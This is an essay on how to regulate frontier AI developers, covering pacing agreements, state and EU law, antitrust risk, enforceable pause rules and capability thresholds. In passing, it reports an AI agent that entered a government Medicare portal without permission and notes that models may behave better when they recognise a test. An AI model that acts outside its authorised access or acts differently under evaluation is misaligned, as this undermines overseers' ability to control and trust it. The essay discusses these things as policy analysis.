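One argument for a common rule applies when each company would hold back if the others did. A law with penalties can then make them all confident enough to do it. Staff at the leading developers argued similarly in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They asked the government to support a global effort to slow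 automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. The signatories, some of them senior, know the pressure at first hand, though they also have a reason to blame competition rather than their employers.

The argument applies only to duties that are useless or ruinous for a company to perform alone. It also requires a law that binds the rivals the company worries about. California can bind OpenAI and Anthropic, but that doesn't assure either of them about a Chinese developer that does no business in the state.

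Another argument is that it's unfair for careful companies to bear the whole cost of safety. They pay for the tests and lose customers during the delays, while careless rivals benefit from the public trust that the careful ones have earned. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who restrict their own freedom in a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. Robert Nozick disagreed. He argued that if neighbours set up a loudspeaker system and take turns entertaining the street, a man doesn't owe them a day of his own time just because he has enjoyed listening.

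Nozick's reply works less well for a careless developer, which already has a duty not to endanger the public. Fairness supports holding every company to the same rule, but it is a poor reason for a company to neglect its duty until the rule takes effect, just as other people's speeding is a poor reason for a driver to speed.

The public has a stronger complaint of unfairness than the companies do. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. The experts judged users and the general public most vulnerable, and developers and governments most responsible for dealing with the risks. They also rated competition between developers among the most severe risks, with about a 17 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nothing changed. That percentage is only an average of opinions. The mismatch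 between who is vulnerable and who is responsible matters more, because a company that doesn't bear most of the harm has too little reason to prevent it.

### Verification and legitimacy

Outsiders can't check most private promises, as the dispute over Anthropic's six-week delay showed. A law can make a company open its records and punish it for lying. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily agreed to embedded evaluators, but a company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave. The need for verification is therefore a good argument for compulsory inspection. It is a weaker argument for limiting the pace of development, since companies might need fewer limits if outsiders could check their promises.

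Inspectors also need to be free to report bad results. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just under the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment in which some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a common fund and subject to spot checks. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. A law that requires audits but lets companies pick friendly auditors may achieve very little.

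The argument from legitimacy is that the public should decide which grave risks it bears, even if a company's judgement is excellent. But legislators may never have asked their voters about AI. American voters did have some say in the midterm elections of November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an exit poll in which more than half said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. This is a mandate to legislate rather than consent to any particular risk, since someone can vote against a local data centre without expressing a view on extinction.

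Legitimacy is another reason not to let the companies settle the pace among themselves. Such an agreement might give them assurance, share the burden fairly and even allow outside checks, but the public would still have no say in it.

### What one company can do alone

| Duty | Can one company meet it alone? | What a common rule adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell users what the model does badly | Yes | Rivals can't win customers by hiding faults |
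| Take reasonable care of users in danger | Yes | A minimum standard that injured users can cite |
| Contain risky tests and warn victims of accidents | Yes | Deadlines and penalties |
| Refuse to sell a model that would help make a biological weapon | Yes | No rival may sell one instead |
| Offer to stop if rivals stop | Yes | Very little |
| Stop together with rivals | No | Each can rely on the others |
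| Keep the total risk from all developers low | No | Limits on every developer |
| Get the public's permission to impose a grave risk | No | A public body that can refuse |

A company can meet nearly all its duties to users, and most of its duties to outsiders, on its own. For example, OpenAI didn't need a statute to tell Australia promptly that its agent had been inside the Medicare portal. Rules are still useful because some companies will neglect these duties, and the people they hurt need a remedy. But the lack of a law from Congress doesn't excuse a company that neglects them.

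A company can't fulfil the duties marked "No" without other companies or a government, but it can work towards them by lobbying for a law and offering to hold back.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The main laws on catastrophic risk come from the European Union and a few American states. Whether they cover a developer depends on how much computing was used to train its model and, in America, also on the company's size. Duties to individual users come mostly from consumer protection and product liability law.

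| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Who has the fullest duties | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> operations with yearly revenue over $500 million | Broadly the same companies as in California |
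| Plan for the worst risks | Assess and reduce them | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Test | Evaluate the model, including by attacking it | Publish a summary of risk assessments before release | Publish a summary of risk assessments before release |
| Report serious incidents | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
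| Stop a dangerous model | The European Commission can restrict or recall it | No such power in the act | No such power in the act |
| Largest penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The EU also requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data, though open models are exempt from some of these duties. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that the EU's extra duties for the riskiest models raise safety practices in a coordinated way. Companies don't need to reach agreements with each other, because the same law applies to all of them.

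California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers and lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. But the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so Anthropic could have dropped its pledge to pause without breaking SB 53. New York's legislators voted to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that ban.

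In 2026 California added laws on auditing, and Illinois enacted its own frontier safety law, SB 315. Congress may still override much of this legislation. *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a bipartisan draft from June that would have made large developers hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models. The draft's safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. The act would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the office of Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lau and colleagues report that by December Trahan was reworking the bill to override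 only weaker state laws.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", which is reasonable, since a company that signs a public promise has a duty to keep it. But a signatory has no assurance that the others will keep their promises, and the public can't demand a penalty if a company breaks one.

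### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

If the only two bakers in a village agree to bake fewer loaves, customers pay more for bread. The agreement is illegal even if both bakers are exhausted. AI companies that agree to improve their models more slowly may also give customers less for their money.

The Sherman Act, America's main antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some agreements outright, including those whose only purpose is to limit output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a pacing agreement could fall into this group, and that a safety justification would then probably not save it.

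In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a rule that barred American engineers from discussing prices until a client had chosen one of them. The engineers said that competing on price would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings. The Court answered that anyone who thinks competition itself is dangerous should take that argument to Congress. AI companies that defend a shared rule by arguing that racing is dangerous may get the same answer.

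Four subscribers to AI services have already filed a proposed class action, on 18 September, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the current name of xAI) of illegally agreeing to slow down. Their main evidence is that Altman of OpenAI, Musk of SpaceXAI and Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. According to Huamani, the plaintiffs also trace the coordination to the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation.

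The case looks difficult to win, because saying in public that everyone should slow down is not the same as agreeing to do it. The subscribers may also struggle to show what they lost. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a separate suit claiming that Google's agreements had held back innovation in search. A judge dismissed it because the consumers had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have existed. Since 1961, American law has also protected competitors who lobby the government together, so a letter asking for government action is one of the safer things that rivals' employees can sign.

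Companies can cooperate in other ways with less antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 statement by the American authorities that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise concerns. By analogy, developers can probably warn each other about new jailbreaks, report accidents and test one another's models. Agreeing on release dates, training budgets or the pace of research is much riskier. Holland & Knight suggest that a court would view companies more favourably if they funded safety research jointly but each set their own timetable. Felstead lists another possible form of collaboration, an agreement to pause only if a test reveals a specific danger, and its risk is probably somewhere in between.

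Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Such a waiver might not cover a slowdown that companies agreed to in those conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI says it needs no exemption to start working with its rivals on safety.

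Antitrust officials were mostly unsympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption made him very suspicious, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, then in charge of antitrust at the Justice Department, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any developer with a concern. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) explains that the two agencies are also rewriting their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000. But guidelines bind only the agencies, so customers could still sue.

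Congress could stop those suits by passing an exemption, but that would leave the companies to choose the pace in private. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected that rules for such an important technology "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies". The subscribers' lawyer makes a similar complaint. A law that directly limits every developer avoids both problems, because companies that obey it aren't making an agreement with each other and voters can remove the people who wrote it. A narrow exemption could still be useful in an emergency, if officials attended the meetings and published a record.

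### Rules that suit the companies they bind

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes its own regulation to serve itself. David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, accuses Anthropic of using fear to win rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replies that the company tries hard to propose rules that slow the leading developers and favour smaller ones (Kahn, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, 2026). Anthropic's published framework partly supports him. It would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly research spending on AI exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

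A start-up below those thresholds would have nothing to comply with. But a leading company can also capture regulation by getting weak rules that replace stronger ones. The bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, reported by Politico on 16 October, gave critics more reason to worry about that.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that the risk would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could act. Companies could pay their own evaluators, provided the fee didn't depend on the result.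 The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports.

SB 53 contains similar figures, but they define the risks a developer must plan for. Anthropic's draft made them a condition for stopping a model, which is much more permissive. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that a model likely to kill only a few people would fall below the threshold.

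Anthropic had a reason to want a judge involved. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the government banned the company from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who thought limits on shutdown powers made some sense for anyone who didn't trust the president to use them responsibly, but still judged the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act in key ways. Distrust of the president can justify requiring a judge's approval, but it hardly explains why the danger must be so large or why states should lose their own rules.

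thezvi reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, promised to revise the draft bill's provisions on state law. By 30 November Amodei was asking for a federal minimum that states could exceed. The company seems to have changed its position because outsiders read the bill and complained. This supports the economist Alex Tabarrok's view, reported by UA.News, that regulatory capture mostly happens slowly and in private, whereas people are debating AI regulation in public.

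EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* lists further benefits that leading companies might gain from a slowdown, such as time to recover their costs and a flattering excuse if progress stalls. These benefits are reasons to examine the companies' proposals closely, but they don't show that slowing down is wrong, since a rule can be good for both the public and Anthropic. Legislators can guard against regulatory capture by writing the rules with people who own no shares in the companies, and by asking what each clause does for people who will never be customers.

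### Losing ground to China

Sacks also says that regulation would handicap the United States against China, which won't accept the same limits. Kahn replies that China already regulates some matters, such as labelling AI-generated content, more strictly than America does. Kahn doesn't answer Sacks's objection with this example, because a labelling rule doesn't slow anyone's research. Kahn's better point is that America won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear materials.

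How much a rule slows a developer depends on what it requires. Reporting an accident within 72 hours takes a developer almost no time, while a year-long halt could erase the whole American lead if Chinese models trail by six to twelve months. The objection is therefore serious against long pauses that bind only American companies, but weak against the laws now in force.

An agreement with China would answer it better. Amodei's proposals range from a shared ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which he thinks is the most feasible, to a speed limit on self-improving models. In ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. China would have to believe that the limit wasn't designed to keep it behind. Amodei has made that harder by also wanting to widen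 America's lead. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes China Daily's objection that a global framework without China "is not quite global".

### When obeying the law is not enough

Legal rules can weaken the motives they are meant to support. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting apparently now felt they were paying for her time.

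The same could happen to an AI company that treats a penalty as the price of a violation. In California, a $1 million penalty would equal about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue, at the yearly rate of $65 billion that Bloomberg reported in August. The European maximum of three per cent would be nearly $2 billion, which is much harder to ignore. The day-care study is a good argument against small fines, but a poor one against law in general. A statute against poisoning rivers doesn't usually lead factory managers to think that poisoning one is acceptable. A law can also give a conscientious manager something to cite when her boss wants to cut a test.

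A company that obeys every law can still do wrong. Legislators write laws for the dangers they have noticed, which in AI may already be out of date, and they set thresholds that are convenient to enforce. A developer that expects its model to help kill 40 people has the same moral duty to hold it back as one that expects 60 deaths, even if a legal threshold falls between those numbers. Heath's argument about gaps in the rules applies here too, and companies that lobbied for a gap have even less excuse for using it.

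Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's agent hurt nobody when it entered the Medicare portal, so the intrusion might not have qualified on that ground. Even if it had, the act would have required OpenAI to tell California's emergency office, but not Services Australia.

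## How should an obligation on an AI developer be written?

California's legislators had to choose which accidents a developer must report, how soon, and to whom. Under the rules they chose, a victim might not be told about an accident. The promises companies write for themselves depend just as much on these details.

### Six parts of a rule

Suppose a town lets a company run its swimming pool on the condition that the company closes it when the water is unsafe. The company will want to stay open on a hot Saturday, and "unsafe" is vague enough for the company to argue that the water is fine. The town could write a better rule with six parts.

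| Part | In the pool's rule | What happens without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Chlorine falls below a set level | The company says the water is safe enough |
| Required act | Close the pool within an hour | The company puts up a warning sign and carries on |
| Who decides | The council's health officer | The company settles doubtful readings in its own favour |
| Who verifies | An inspector who takes samples without warning | Nobody outside learns of the bad readings |
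| Sanction | A fine for each day the pool stays open | Staying open costs the company nothing |
| How the rule may change | The council changes it, after public notice | The company lowers the set level on the first hot weekend |

AI companies' promises have been weak at each of these points. OpenAI's 2018 promise to help a careful rival has no usable trigger, and Anthropic's promise to "strongly consider" a pause only requires the company to think about one. OpenAI decided for itself when its model Astra had become critically dangerous. Nobody outside Anthropic could verify its six-week training delay. The chemical industry's safety programme never expelled anyone. Anthropic's old pledge to pause had a trigger and a required act, but the company could rewrite it. thezvi observes that Anthropic can also change the pledge's replacement at any time, so outsiders have to trust the company to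 keep it.

Verifying what a company did is a separate job from deciding whether it was enough. Anthropic has let outsiders examine its safety work, but it will judge for itself in January whether its safeguards are good enough to resume training.

A promise can bind someone morally without having all six parts. A man who promises to water his neighbour's plants is bound even if he hasn't named an inspector. The missing parts matter when the people relying on a promise can't see what the promiser is doing and the promiser has a strong reason to break it.

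### Thresholds that a company would rather not reach

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old pledge as a binary trigger. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that this trigger gave the company a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so would bring very costly safeguards or even a pause. A team can avoid declaring a crossing without lying if it chooses an easier test, treats an unclear result as negative, or postpones the test until after the launch. The public then loses the safeguards and gets a misleading picture of the danger.

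The old policy's escape clause, which covered the case where rivals were careless, had a similar fault. Williams and Freund think that using it would have given the company a reason to argue that its own model added little to the total risk, even when it added a lot.

An obligation should have someone outside the company run the test, and should treat a missing or unclear result as if the model had crossed the threshold, so that the company gains nothing by waiting. Anthropic did something like this voluntarily in May 2025, when it switched on stricter protections because it could no longer show that the danger was low. Smaller steps also help, since a company has less reason to hide that it has reached a threshold if the next safeguard delays it by a week rather than a year. Requiring very little of a company at the threshold would also remove the incentive to hide, but crossing it would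 then no longer protect anyone.

Precise thresholds go out of date quickly. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, notes that models had mostly outgrown the tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 by the time of GPT-4. If a 2020 law had required developers to pause when a model scored high on those tests, it would have applied to ordinary chatbots a few years later.

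Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, recommended that companies publish rough commitments early and keep improving them, as they do with their products. He thought critics should pay less attention to the lack of rigour and more to how often companies revised their frameworks and whether they settled the open questions. This is good advice for a company that is still learning. But a company can also revise a rule because it has become burdensome, and outsiders can't easily tell why a rule was revised, especially if they don't notice the change. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic's main version history did not flag the removal of one early promise, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page discussed it.

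Vague rules last much longer than precise ones. "Keep the risk acceptable" will suit the models of 2040 as well as today's, but a company can always claim to have complied with it. Legislators can avoid some of the problem by stating the general duty and naming the decision-maker in the statute, then letting a regulator set and update the numbers.

### Rewriting the pledge to pause

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original policy as requiring the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outpaced its safety procedures. The simplest form of this obligation is "We will pause if our safeguards are inadequate." Focusing on one danger, such as a model that helps amateurs make a biological weapon, helps make it enforceable. The numbers below are invented.

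The rule has to define "inadequate" by something an outsider can observe. It could apply if, in a supervised trial, volunteers with an ordinary science degree who use an unprotected version of the model complete twice as many steps of a harmless practice task as volunteers who have only a search engine. It would also apply if the result was unclear or the company hadn't finished the trial before staff began using the model for everyday work. The company could then no longer use its own judgement to make an exception, even if it knew that the model had helped only with steps that any textbook explains.

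This would lead to false alarms. Suppose that 5 models in every 100 are dangerous, and that the trial flags nine in ten of those but wrongly flags one in ten of the others. On average it would flag 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 harmless ones, so about two pauses in three would be unnecessary. A company free to use its judgement could release the harmless models without a pause, but it would have the same commercial reason to release the dangerous ones. If an unnecessary pause lasts a few weeks and a dangerous release could kill thousands of people, the false alarms are worth accepting.

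In the pledge, "pause" could mean stopping the release, the company's own use of the model, or the training of the next one. Under the rewritten rule, the company would have 24 hours to restrict the model to safety staff and stop training stronger models. It could resume once outside experts had spent 1,000 hours trying to get past the safeguards and failed. The company could no longer finish a training run that had two days left, or choose a cheaper remedy such as selling only to customers whose identity it had checked. Stopping the training may be unnecessary for this danger, since an amateur can't misuse a model without access to it. This question didn't arise under the pledge, which didn't say which danger the pause was for.

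A regulator would assign an evaluator to judge both the trial and the attack on the safeguards. The company could appeal to a panel, but would have to stay paused while the panel took up to three weeks to answer. The people who know the model best would no longer make the final decision, and an engineer who was right would still have to wait.

To verify the pause, inspectors would need to see who had used the model and what the company's chips had been used for, and to question staff without a manager present. The company would have to give up some secrecy, so it might reasonably insist that the inspectors keep its methods confidential and not work for a rival for a year afterwards.

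A fine has to be larger than what the company gains by breaking the rule, after allowing for the chance that nobody finds out. If the fine were 4 per cent of yearly revenue for each week of violation, and half of all violations came to light, the company would lose an average of 2 per cent per week of violation, slightly more than a week's revenue. A lead over rivals may be worth more than that, so a court should also be able to order the company to stop. The company could then no longer break the rule and pay the fine, even for a good reason such as using the model against a cyberattack in progress, so the regulator would need the power to grant an exception within hours.

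Finally, only the regulator could change the rule, after giving 60 days' notice and publishing its reasons. Everyone would therefore have to follow a badly designed test for another two months, whereas Anthropic could once have fixed it in an afternoon.

The whole rule might then read:

> A developer must arrange a supervised trial to test whether its model helps people with an ordinary science degree to make a biological weapon. If the model at least doubles what they can do, if the result is unclear, or if the trial is unfinished when staff begin everyday use, the developer must within 24 hours restrict the model to safety staff and stop training stronger ones. It may resume when an evaluator assigned by the regulator finds that the safeguards have withstood 1,000 hours of expert attack. Inspectors may examine its records and question its staff. The developer is fined 4 per cent of yearly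 revenue for each week of violation, and a court may order it to comply. The regulator may grant emergency exceptions, and may change these terms if it gives 60 days' notice and publishes its reasons.

A wise and honest company would probably make better decisions under the original pledge. But the public can't tell whether a company is wise and honest, and has no remedy under the pledge if it isn't.

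A company can adopt parts of such a rule without waiting for a regulator. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could promise a minimum staff or budget for its safety goals, or require its board to approve any model above a certain level of capability. These promises would be a fairly small burden, and outsiders could check them much more easily than a promise to be careful.

### Outcomes, procedures and disclosure

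Legislators can forbid a bad result, require particular precautions, or require a company to tell people what it is doing.

A rule about outcomes lets the company decide how to comply. A factory that must keep lead in the river below a limit can choose its own filter, and may find a cheaper one than the government would have. Such rules suit harms that happen often enough to count, such as wrong drug doses in the answers to ten thousand medical questions. They work less well for catastrophes, because the penalty would come too late and the company couldn't pay for the damage. A legislator could instead limit the probability of a catastrophe, but nobody can measure that well enough to enforce the limit.

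Companies can also cheat on the measurement. American regulators revealed in 2015 that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model might behave better during tests without anyone intending it. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested.

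Inspectors can check precautions before anything goes wrong. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July, which would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways of shutting them down. An inspector could test a shutdown switch at any time. But a company can take every required precaution and still be dangerous, because a switch is no use if nobody notices in time that it is needed. Lists of precautions also go out of date as the technology changes.

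Requiring disclosure demands the least foresight from legislators, because they don't have to know which safeguard is best, but it helps only if somebody can act on what they read. thezvi values the risk reports that companies publish voluntarily, because they often contain things that embarrass the company or alarm everyone else. But he doesn't know how a law could specify a report that a reluctant company would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic already has a separate document for California's law alongside its own policy. A company may have a legitimate reason to keep its legal duties apart from its other plans, but the separation suggests that reports required by law may be less frank than voluntary ones.

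Disclosure is probably the best place to start with dangers that nobody understands well. Once people know which precautions work, legislators should require those precautions, as the rewritten pause rule does by requiring a trial and an attack on the safeguards.

### Amodei's five principles

On 18 November Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that nobody knew what pacing AI meant or how anyone would carry it out. Twelve days later Dario Amodei offered part of an answer, an outline of a federal law for frontier developers only. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and UA.News describe its five principles, under which a company would have to:

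1. Assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and report serious incidents.
2. Let the government or licensed outsiders test its models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A regulator could block the training, internal use or release of a model that was too dangerous.
3. Give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's.
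4. Wait before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.
5. Meet safety requirements before training or deploying models beyond certain levels of capability.

Amodei considered limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, but he prefers thresholds based on what a model can do. Computing power is easier to measure, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. Amodei proposes no numbers himself and would have a qualified agency set the thresholds.

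This is much stricter than the draft bill Anthropic was circulating in October. According to thezvi, the company's chief federal lobbyist said that some ideas, including those on pacing, were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into law.

The waiting period is the most specific proposal. Amodei fears full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better version of itself without human involvement, and the new version then does the same. Under his proposal, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next frontier model. The developer could use the new model for safety work during the wait, and an agency could extend the wait.

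Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model builds its successor in 160 days and each later model takes half as long as the one before it. Five generations take 160 + 80 + 40 + 20 + 10 = 310 days. If every model first has to wait 60 days, and no other work continues during the wait, the total is 610 days. The wait lengthens the first step by just over a third but makes the last one seven times as long. It therefore slows AI development most when development is fastest, which is why Amodei compares it to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. In practice the delay would be shorter, because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

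A company could get round the rule by releasing its improvements in small steps, so that no single model was "much more capable" than the last. The exemption for safety work would be hard to police, because a program that monitors a training run for danger may also help engineers speed it up. Inspectors would need to see what the staff had asked the new model to do. The wait is of limited use unless somebody examines the model during that time and can extend the wait if they find a problem.

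Anthropic is trying a shorter version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and may lengthen the wait. In the invented example, the 14-day wait would bring the total to 380 days. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The trial has a fairly clear trigger and required act, but Anthropic decides which models and work it covers, faces no penalty for breaking it, and can end it at any time.

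Anthropic is consistent in asking for a law that requires a longer wait than it accepts alone, since it would fall less far behind its rivals if they had to wait too. It could make the trial more useful by publishing how often staff asked for exemptions and what they wanted to do, so that legislators would know whether the rule works in practice.

Some critics think even 90 days is far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Since America's lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks the plan probably needs an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate, and resume, slowly, only if China seemed determined to race regardless. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states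 to build powerful AI first. Much of their disagreement is about how long it will take to make such systems safe, since American rules might be enough if it takes a year or two but can't be if it takes ten.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to outlaw AI that is "too powerful for humans to control" and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do it. The ban's requirement is clear, but it is hard to define which systems would trigger it. According to WLRN, a summary of the bill defined superintelligence partly as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Today's models are better than most people at mathematics and worse at many other things, so someone would still have to decide which abilities count.

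### OpenAI's capability tiers

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, propose "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits would be arranged in tiers, and a company that reached the top of one tier would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before moving to the next. At the first limit, the main question would be whether people could still monitor the models, which has become harder as models have grown more capable.

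OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to place models in tiers. A language model predicts text by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, its log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over a long text it hasn't seen. Its perplexity is *e* raised to that average, and a lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a log-perplexity of ln 4, about 1.39, and a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens each time.

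On 22 November, Pachocki published OpenAI's log-perplexity figures, measured on its own computer code. The perplexities below follow from them if he used natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4, which could reason usefully in steps | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| The model that began to produce major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.1 |
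| The range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2.0 |

A rule based on this measure might forbid developers from going below 0.70 until they could monitor their models well enough. Pachocki's example of such a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that his plan doesn't specify what the milestone is, how to measure it, or who would verify it.

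Pachocki admits that companies measure perplexity on different texts and that nobody knows the lowest possible score. A regulator could make scores more comparable by testing every model on the same secret text and measuring perplexity per character, because companies also divide text into tokens differently.

A more serious weakness is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its score. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed most of the progress of those years. Perplexity may be a useful early warning, but it would be a poor trigger on its own.

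Publishing the scores also lets rivals see how close they are to each other, which made the race more dangerous in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. OpenAI accepted a competitive disadvantage when it published its own figures, and the public benefits from that openness. If scores became compulsory, though, companies could report them confidentially to a regulator.

### Who would decide and enforce

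Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they don't say which institution would make that decision. UA.News points out that OpenAI also doesn't explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's statement that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control is a serious moral commitment, but a company could sincerely agree with it and still think its next model was safe enough.

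Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei's call in September, but he has long emphasised international institutions. In a 2023 interview with the Guardian, he suggested starting with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews research for governments. An international centre for safety research could follow, and perhaps one day an auditor like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

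The IPCC writes reports but can't inspect anyone. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites under agreements with governments, and can report a country that breaks them to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto penalties. A body like the IAEA could therefore judge whether a developer had met a standard, but it would need governments to stop a developer that hadn't.

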